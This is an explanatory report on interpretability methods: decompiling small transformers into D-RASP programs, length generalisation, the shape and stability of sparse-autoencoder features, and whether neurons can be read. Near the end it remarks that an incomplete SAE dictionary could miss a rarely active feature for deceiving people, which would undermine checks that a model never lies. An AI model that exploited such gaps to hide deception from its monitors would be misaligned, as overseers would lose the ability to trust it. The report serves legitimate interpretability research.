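Each product becomes a `select` with its own table. The size of the token–token table depends only on the number of possible tokens, not on the width of the residual stream. Later layers work the same way, with a new variable for every path that information can take through the network.

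Layer normalisation gets in the way. This is the rescaling step that the equations at the start of the report left out, and it divides a vector by the spread of its own entries:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε).

The divisor depends on all the parts of the vector, so the sum no longer splits into independent terms. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant, which makes the step linear. They prove that if this replacement leaves the network's outputs unchanged, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and its entries can be calculated from the network's weights.

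### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program for a network with four layers and four attention heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines. Each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so the four heads in a layer multiply the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable then doubles that number. The count therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer, which starts with 2,000 variables, needs about 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` operations.

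Huang and colleagues avoid writing all of this out by pruning in stages. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, then expand the remaining connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual `select` operations. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and closing the gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. Training penalises open gates and any difference between the outputs of the pruned and original networks. Varying the penalty on open gates gives programs of different lengths.

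A program counts as a success if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, it gives the same answer as the network at every position where the network has to predict something. The researchers keep the shortest successful program.

The 16-million-line program came from a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines. The shorter program averages the `token` vectors to get each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and picks the highest-scoring letter. A one-layer network for the same task was translated into 56 lines, which shrank to essentially the same three.

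The researchers then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library they wrote by hand. The library has seven matrix patterns, including "same token", "a fixed distance back", "every kth position" and "all positions equally". Its functions include leaving a vector unchanged, keeping only its largest entry, and combining several tokens into one joint variable. If no entry fits, they simplify a matrix where possible and display it as a heat map, and for a function they show which inputs lead to which outputs.

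The library named only a minority of the operations in the published programs, replacing 34 per cent of `select` operations, 30 per cent of `project` operations and 19 per cent of MLP functions. On average, the replacements didn't reduce agreement with the networks, but in two programs they lowered it from 92 to 80 per cent and from 94 to 86 per cent. Those two programs therefore passed the 90 per cent test only in their less readable form, without the replacements.

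### A copying program and a sorting program

The library worked best on a network that copies a list of different numbers. Given "14 23 6 9" and a separator, the network writes out "14 23 6 9" and an end marker. The program first uses the "one position back" pattern to store the previous token at every position:

| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

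The program then uses the "same token" pattern to find the position whose previous token matches the current token, and outputs the token there. After the network has written 14, for example, the program finds 14 in the bottom row under 23 and outputs 23. At the separator, a special rule selects the position whose previous token is the start marker, so the copy begins with 14. After the final 9, the matching position holds only the separator, and a constant bias toward the end marker makes the program output that marker.

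These are the induction heads that researchers had already found in language models by other means. The pruning and the library produced the whole explanation automatically, including how the copying starts and stops. The program matched the network on 94 per cent of inputs.

The sorting program is just as short but harder to name. Suppose the list is 10, 15, 4 and 9, and the network has just written 4. The program's `select` gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, so 9 gets the most weight, followed by 10 and 15. A function then outputs the entry with the most weight, which is 9. At the separator, the program selects the smallest number to begin with. After 15, no number is larger, so the weights spread out, and the function turns this spread into the end marker.

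Neither the `select` matrix nor the function matched a library entry, and the researchers worked out what they do from heat maps and sample inputs. The library has no entry for "slightly larger". It has one for keeping the largest value, which is roughly what the function does, but that entry doesn't turn spread-out weights into an end marker.

A researcher used the phrase "slightly larger" to summarize a matrix with at least 22,500 entries, since the task uses about 150 different numbers. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of description length, because a five-line program can contain a large table. Such a program is simple only if the table also has a short description.

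A network for nested brackets shows what a readable function can look like. It has to predict which symbols may come next when brackets can be at most four deep. The program averages all the tokens, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. It allows another opening bracket only if

share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of start markers.

There is always exactly one start marker, so multiplying both sides by the number of tokens gives the correct rule, which is that fewer than four brackets are open. The network counts in units of the start marker, much as the RASP histogram program does. The function matched no library entry, but the researchers could read the rule from the function's inputs and outputs.

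### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it still works on inputs longer than those in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which introduced the RASP-L language, conjectured that transformers tend to length-generalise when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

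Later work restated the conjecture in C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) explains that, under a formal model of training, transformers provably generalise to longer inputs if the task has a program in C-RASP with certain position operations. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this idealised model as a series of transformers, trained on ever longer inputs, that settle on one algorithm. The guarantee doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP in general, the required length grows faster than any computable function. For two restricted versions of the language, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) bounds the number of training examples by an exponential function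 of the size of the smallest program.

The predictions have held up well in experiments. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express a given regular language (a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise). In its tests, transformers generalised reliably to longer inputs on languages that C-RASP can express, but their accuracy on longer inputs collapsed for the other languages.

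These results show that a program for the task exists, but a network that generalises might use a different method. D-RASP offers a more direct test of which method a network uses. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no `pos` variable, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

For each task, many networks were trained with different settings, and the one that generalised best was kept. A network counted as generalising if it was right on at least 90 per cent of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

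| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks that failed were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. One formal language in the "did not generalise" column is a borderline case, because its network scored 88.3 per cent on the longest inputs.

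The 17 successes are strong evidence that ordinary training can produce networks with short D-RASP programs. The programs came from the networks' weights and reproduced the networks' answers on inputs three times as long as those in training.

### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues view the failed extractions as a finding about transformers, "not as a failure of the method". They conclude that networks that don't generalise probably use tangled methods with no short program. Pruning gave them some further evidence for this. When they kept the original layer normalisation and pruned only the connections, most of the networks for which extraction had failed still needed a large share of their connections.

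The five languages that generalised but did not decompile are a better test, because on this theory their networks should have short programs. All five failed when the researchers replaced layer normalisation with a linear step. This happens before the library is used, so a missing library entry can't be the reason. Nor are the tasks too complicated for D-RASP, since each has a short program that is easy to write by hand:

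| Language | Which strings it allows | A short program |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row | fetch the previous token, and forbid 0 if it and the current token are both 0 |
| Brackets, depth 3 | nested at most three deep | use the depth-4 rule with 3 instead of 4 |
| (aaaa)* | a number of a's divisible by four | find the distance from the start, and allow the end if it is divisible by four |
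| (abab)* | "abab" repeated any number of times | use the distance from the start to look up the next symbol |
| {0,1,2}*02* | the last symbol other than 2 is 0 | read the most recent symbol other than 2, and allow the end if it is 0 |

For the bracket language, the networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 decompiled but the one for depth 3 did not, though it had the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as the depth-2 network. It would be odd if three-deep brackets were the only ones without a simple method.

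But a short program for the task might not be the one the network runs. The depth-3 network may use layer normalisation in its algorithm. One unmatched bracket is a tenth of a ten-token input but less than a hundredth of a 150-token input, so its effect on an average shrinks as the input grows. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the vector, which could strengthen the signal again. If the network did this, its method would be simple, but D-RASP would have no convenient way to express one of its steps. The language allows any function at a single position, including layer normalisation, but that function would have to take in every variable at once, and the separate readable tables would be lost. In this sense, the linearity assumption also limits the language's vocabulary.

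The last language in the table is a version of "flip-flop", which C-RASP provably cannot express, even with position operations. Huang and colleagues note that the failed extraction agrees with this theory and suggest that the network's perfect score may reflect an easy test set. But the theory is about programs that must handle inputs of any length, while D-RASP's `pos` variable covers only inputs up to a fixed maximum. The program in the table works within that limit, so the theory doesn't fully explain the failure.

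A search can also miss a program that exists. The network for brackets of depth 12 fell slightly below 90 per cent agreement after the first stage of pruning and reached that threshold only after later stages. If the researchers had treated the first result as final, they would have recorded it as another network without a simple program.

Some failures depended on which inputs the program had to match. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but mostly failed on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six then passed the layer-normalisation step, but the other three still had almost no agreement. So three of the original failures came from the networks' erratic behaviour on long inputs, and those networks may have had short programs for the inputs they could handle. The researchers reply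 that such programs wouldn't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs. This is true, but it doesn't show that the networks had no simple program for short ones.

Generalisation and successful decompilation also match less closely when the random seed changes. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their seed. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two sets differed. On one copying task, all ten networks generalised and seven were decompiled. On a task with three interleaved votes, none generalised and two were decompiled. Both labels depend on a 90 per cent threshold, so some of these mismatches may be near misses.

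Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program if layer normalisation can't be made linear or if the MLPs can't be split. They consider this uncommon because the linear replacement usually works for networks that generalise, but it failed for five of the 22 tasks on which a network generalised. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple program, and the evidence is weakest when extraction fails at the layer-normalisation step.

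Measuring how often D-RASP extraction misses a known program would be a useful next step. Weiss and colleagues had already trained ordinary transformers to copy the attention patterns of RASP programs. Testing the method on networks like these would show how much to conclude from a failure on a network whose program is unknown.

### Programs for language models

Nobody has extracted a complete program from a large language model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, in *Decompiling Transformers*, limit their result to "small models and simple tasks". They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training text is so varied, but a model might contain short programs for particular tasks. This is plausible because induction heads work like the copying program.

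Another technical obstacle is that the method applies only to transformers that represent positions as GPT-2 does, while most current models use other schemes. Layer normalisation may be less of a problem, because earlier researchers fine-tuned language models to work without its nonlinear part and lost little performance. However, the extracted program would then describe the fine-tuned model, not the original.

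Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, which describes individual attention heads in Python. They recorded where each head attended on simple children's stories, gave a summary of the results to a language model, and asked it to write a function that predicts the attention pattern from the text. The functions could use standard software for analysing grammar. The language model revised each function once, producing 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

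The fit score is the overlap between the real and predicted attention weights divided by their combined extent. For example, if a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7 and the combined extent is 1.3, so the score is 54 per cent. When each head could be matched with any program in the collection, the reported averages were 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama, although an appendix gives lower figures of 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. For over 95 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program had been written for a different head.

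The researchers then replaced the heads' attention patterns in the running models with the programs, starting with the programs that fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. Accuracy on six question-answering tests did not fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40 per cent of the heads.

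Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. This is hard to accept for GPT-2 and TinyLlama because, on the question-answering tests, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same results as deleting them until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted. Many of these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little, so a program for them is easy to write correctly. The programs did better than deletion once more important heads were replaced.

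The programs also leave out most of the mechanism. They predict where a head attends, but the model's weights still determine what information the head moves. They also start from the text, bypassing all the earlier layers. If a program calls a grammar parser to find the main word of a phrase, it may predict the head's attention accurately, but it doesn't explain how the model finds that word. D-RASP traces each variable back through the network to its tokens and positions, but so far researchers have done that only for small networks trained on a single task.

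## What a sparse autoencoder's design lets it find

Researchers chose the operations in D-RASP, and they also chose Python for describing attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its primitives from the network's activations, so nobody has to guess in advance which concepts the network uses. But an SAE still relies on strong assumptions about how the network stores those concepts.

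### Learned directions in a fixed form

An SAE is a tool for dictionary learning, the search for directions whose sparse weighted sums reproduce a network's activations. It has two parts. The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives each latent a score, then sets most of the scores to zero. The resulting list z is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction d by its entry in the code and adds up the results:

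x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ.

Training adjusts both parts to make a loss such as this one small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises active latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a typical SAE for the open model Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents for activation vectors with 2,304 entries, and between 80 and 320 were active at once.

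Training determines which directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses, but its design fixes the form of every explanation as a sum of a few directions with no negative weights. An SAE therefore cannot produce an explanation such as "these latents lie on a circle" or "this layer rotates the vector by 30 degrees", whatever the data look like.

The most common designs differ in which scores they set to zero. A ReLU SAE sets every negative score to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores, so its loss needs no penalty for active latents.

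### Which regions of activation space a latent can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the zeroing step determines which concepts an SAE can find. It describes the step as a projection, which replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some allowed set. A ReLU encoder allows any list without negative numbers, so it turns (3, −1, 2) into (3, 0, 2). A TopK encoder with k = 1 also requires at most one nonzero entry, so it gives (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which decides whether each latent is on or off.

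The allowed set determines the shape of the region where a latent can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, that region is one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a network stores temperatures along a line, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. One latent can be active only for cold and another only for hot, but none can be active only for mild, because any region that includes 2 must also include 1 or 3.

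In a TopK SAE, a latent's score must also be among the k highest for the latent to activate. If the biases are zero, doubling the activation vector doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the vector's direction affects which latents are selected. Hindupur and colleagues therefore describe TopK as assuming that concepts are separated by angle. TopK also allows the same number of active latents for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

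Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, and at most about 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In a second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for the larger clusters and explained 80 per cent of the variance for nearly all of them.

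The paper's alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a prototype, which is a point in activation space. The latent's score is minus the squared distance between its prototype and the input. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the scores are −0.1, −0.3 and −2. Sparsemax adds 0.7 to each and replaces the remaining negative number with zero, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A latent with a prototype at 2 could now pick out mild temperatures. The number of active latents can also vary from one input to the next.

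SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. Its latents were also the best at distinguishing ten classes of images from the activations of DINOv2, a vision model, with perfect scores on a few classes such as French horns and petrol pumps. Its success on the artificial clusters was expected, because the researchers designed it for exactly the properties those clusters have. The images are better evidence, although ten classes that never overlap are an easy case for a method based on the nearest prototype. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design in general, and they point out that it makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts.

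Scoring latents one at a time can also understate what an SAE has learned. If one latent is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, both are active only for mild temperatures. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a finite set of examples, some group of ReLU latents can be jointly active on a concept and nothing else exactly when no other example lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. In one of the paper's tests, the best single latent scored 0.405 on a cluster surrounded by others, while seven latents together scored 0.887. No such group could pick out "cold or hot", however, because mild lies between them.

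The same study looked at how 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B represent the first letter of a token. For each letter, it took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "the letter b near the start" would describe it better. A researcher looking for first letters could easily have labelled it "starts with b".

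### Seven days and 365 days

Continuous concepts are awkward for an SAE even when a flat boundary can separate each value from the others. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with day j at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)).

Two coordinates describe each day. An SAE's latents cannot have negative activations, so it could use four latents, for right, left, up and down. At most two would be active at once, and the four together would reconstruct every day exactly.

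The SAE could instead use seven latents, one for each day. If a latent's score is the dot product of the input with its day's position, that day scores 1 and the two neighbouring days score 0.62. With a threshold of 0.7, the latent is active only on its own day.

The loss is lower with the seven day latents than with the four latents. Both codes reconstruct the days perfectly, but the activations of the four add up to 1.27 on average, while those of the seven always add up to 1. If the dictionary has enough room, the sparsity penalty therefore pushes the SAE towards a separate latent for every day.

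Two coordinates and the same four latents are still enough for the 365 days of the year. The other approach needs 365 latents, one for each day. Neighbouring days score 0.99985, so each threshold would have to lie between that and 1, and a little noise would activate the wrong latent. A real SAE would more likely learn latents that each cover a stretch of the year.

The two descriptions also differ in how easily they combine with other explanations. If coordinates give each day's position on a circle, moving to the next day is a single rotation, by about 51 degrees for the week or about one degree for the year. With a latent for each day, the same step needs a separate rule for every day, which means seven rules for the week or 365 for the year.

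*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of description SAEs learn in practice. A manifold here is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a curve or the surface of a sphere. The researchers found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

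An SAE can represent a shape in three ways. In capture, one small group of latents covers the whole shape, as the four latents do for the circle. In shattering, each latent covers a different piece of the shape, as the day latents do. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group covers the whole shape. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs moved from shattering to capture to dilution as k increased, and capture worked best near k = 4.

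The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and analysed only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, the SAEs needed far more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions, which is dilution. For the shape that represents calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone could label each of these latents correctly without noticing that they belong to one shape.

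The latents still reconstruct the activations well, so the shape is not lost, and Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover it by grouping latents after training. They looked for pairs that were active together more or less often than the rest of the dictionary would explain. Day latents, for example, would be active together less often. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a previously unidentified group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions, as earlier work had done, did not separate the known groups. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping as a workaround until there are methods that treat shapes as basic units, because latents with several roles make the groups unreliable.

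### Counting the characters in a line

Language models often see text with a fixed line width. To continue it, they have to predict where each line ends. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. This is difficult because the model receives tokens as numbers that don't show how long each word is.

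*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in two vocabularies, features and geometry. The features came from a dictionary of 10 million latents, trained with a variant of the SAE. Ten of them track the number of characters in the line so far. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next at 45 to 65, and the rest continue the pattern. For most character counts, two are active.

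To describe the geometry, the researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features follow this curve closely, with slight kinks. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a researcher who relied on the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

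A curve keeps 150 counts apart using vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. The curve also allows a rotation to shift every count by about the same amount, which the model uses to detect the end of a line of text. An attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break whenever the current line is almost full, whatever its width.

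One such head alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar for both. The model sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which separates all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word are represented in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

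Described in features, the same comparison is a collection of interactions, such as one between "this line has 35 to 50 characters" and "the previous line had 40 to 60". Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". The feature description is correct, but it takes many separate statements to express what the geometric description captures as a single rotation. To test the geometry, the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

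The dictionary still helped the researchers find the mechanism, because its features showed them what to look for. They had first tried probes and interventions without it and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They warn that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to apply when nobody knows which variable a shape represents.

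T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found SAE latents in open models with similar hill-shaped responses to line position, but automatic labels often missed their role in counting. This is a serious practical problem because researchers must notice that the parts of a mechanism are related before they can reconstruct it.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives three requirements for such features: they should be unique, the list should be complete, and no feature should divide into smaller ones.

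"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's dictionary is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method it calls SAE stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the two SAEs probably overlap, and the same information is counted twice. In GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents tended to improve the reconstruction, which shows that smaller dictionaries leave out information that larger ones capture.

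Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which the paper illustrates with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. This gives it a lower sparsity penalty, although the nine latents contain no new information and "blue" no longer has its own latent. This is one reason to consider choosing dictionaries by description length, which also includes the length of the description of the dictionary itself.

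Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

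The parts found by the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, trained to represent its inputs as sparse sums, so there is no more reason to treat its parts as basic than there was to treat the original latents that way. The experiment shows that many latents can be split, but it does not show where the splitting should stop.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

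Changing only the random numbers from which an SAE starts training can change the dictionary it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted two latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30 per cent of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. When the researchers trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so a single training run can miss features that a person would recognise.

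Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 SAEs for GPT-2 and found more agreement. A typical latent had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were smaller. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The results depended on the SAE's design:

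| Design | Average active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents activated less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words.

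As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Geometry can explain this. An SAE could describe points on a sphere with six latents that point both ways along three perpendicular axes, and any three perpendicular axes would do. If a latent from one run points midway between the three axes of another run, its best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.58. The test would count that latent as missing, although both runs describe the sphere equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial features confined to a plane, but they caution that it may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

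Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is basic, either. Every run could learn the same nine combinations of colour and shape because the penalty is lower for them. ReLU's high stability also came with worse reconstruction. Using neurons as primitives at least avoids the question of seeds, because it requires no second round of training.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can label its latents. A model describes a latent after reading texts that activate it, and a model then uses that description to predict where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in the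 larger networks.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the tokens it receives. A latent that is active only on the word "river" is easy to label, even if the network does nothing useful with the word. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The label score did not reflect this difference. Agreement between seeds better distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed.

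Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active, so a good reconstruction was little evidence of whether the SAE had found the rarer ones.

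They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping the decoder's directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on labelling (0.87 versus 0.90) and on detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 versus 0.72), and about as well on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 versus 0.72).

This comparison is less damaging than it first looks, because the restricted SAEs could still learn a lot. Their directions had to stay "close" to their starting points, but that only meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction can meet that requirement and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

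When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE fell from 85 to 58 per cent, and editing scores for another design, BatchTopK, fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Only the scores for detecting concepts hardly changed, probably because some of the tens of thousands of random latents will match a concept by chance. The detection test is clearly inadequate, but the evidence against the other tests is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

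### Using a dictionary that is not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a list of the features a model really uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is a reasonable defence, because two dictionaries that divide the same circle at different points can both help a researcher notice the circle.

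The line-break study is the best evidence for this view. The researchers used a dictionary to find a mechanism they had failed to find by other means, then confirmed it with interventions on average activations, which did not depend on the dictionary. A dictionary trained with another seed might have divided the counts differently, but the six-dimensional curve and the heads that rotate it would still be there. The collapse of stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights also suggests that SAEs pick up structure that comes from training.

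The defence doesn't extend to claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose recall that researchers once hoped to list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. Such a check would require a complete dictionary. The artificial data from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the features an SAE misses are mostly rarely active, and a feature for deceiving people might be active very rarely.

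## Whether single neurons can serve as units of explanation

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. By November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's own fellows programme were arguing that neurons are mostly readable. If they are right, researchers can skip training a dictionary, at least for the MLP blocks. But the networks, the tests and the ways of describing neurons had all changed a great deal in between.

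### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) described neurons in image classifiers with a fixed list of about 1,200 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. People had marked the pixels that showed each concept in each image. For each neuron, the researchers compared the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent with the pixels marked for each concept. Each concept's score was the area the two regions shared divided by their combined area. The researchers named the neuron after the highest-scoring concept if its score was above 0.04.

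In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept this scoring method but let concepts combine through AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 100 pixels:

| Description | Pixels it covers | Of these, active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200 | 60 | 0.25 |
| water AND NOT blue | 80 | 50 | 0.38 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 120 | 80 | 0.57 |

The neuron is the same in every row, but a researcher with only single concepts would call it a poor water detector.

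Real scores were much lower. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, an increase of 68 per cent. One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports ground. Allowing longer formulas couldn't lower the score, because the search could always keep the short one. Some of the longer formulas also joined concepts that had little to do with each other, so a better fit didn't always make a neuron easier to understand.

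Bau and colleagues also checked whether neurons were better units than other directions. When they randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the rotated directions matched far fewer concepts than the neurons had, although the layer still held the same information. This is good evidence that neurons are not arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that they are the best ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations.

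### The low scores of 2023

Language models have no pixels to mark, so researchers had to describe neurons in ordinary English. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model. A human rater scored neurons and learned features on a 14-point rubric, without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

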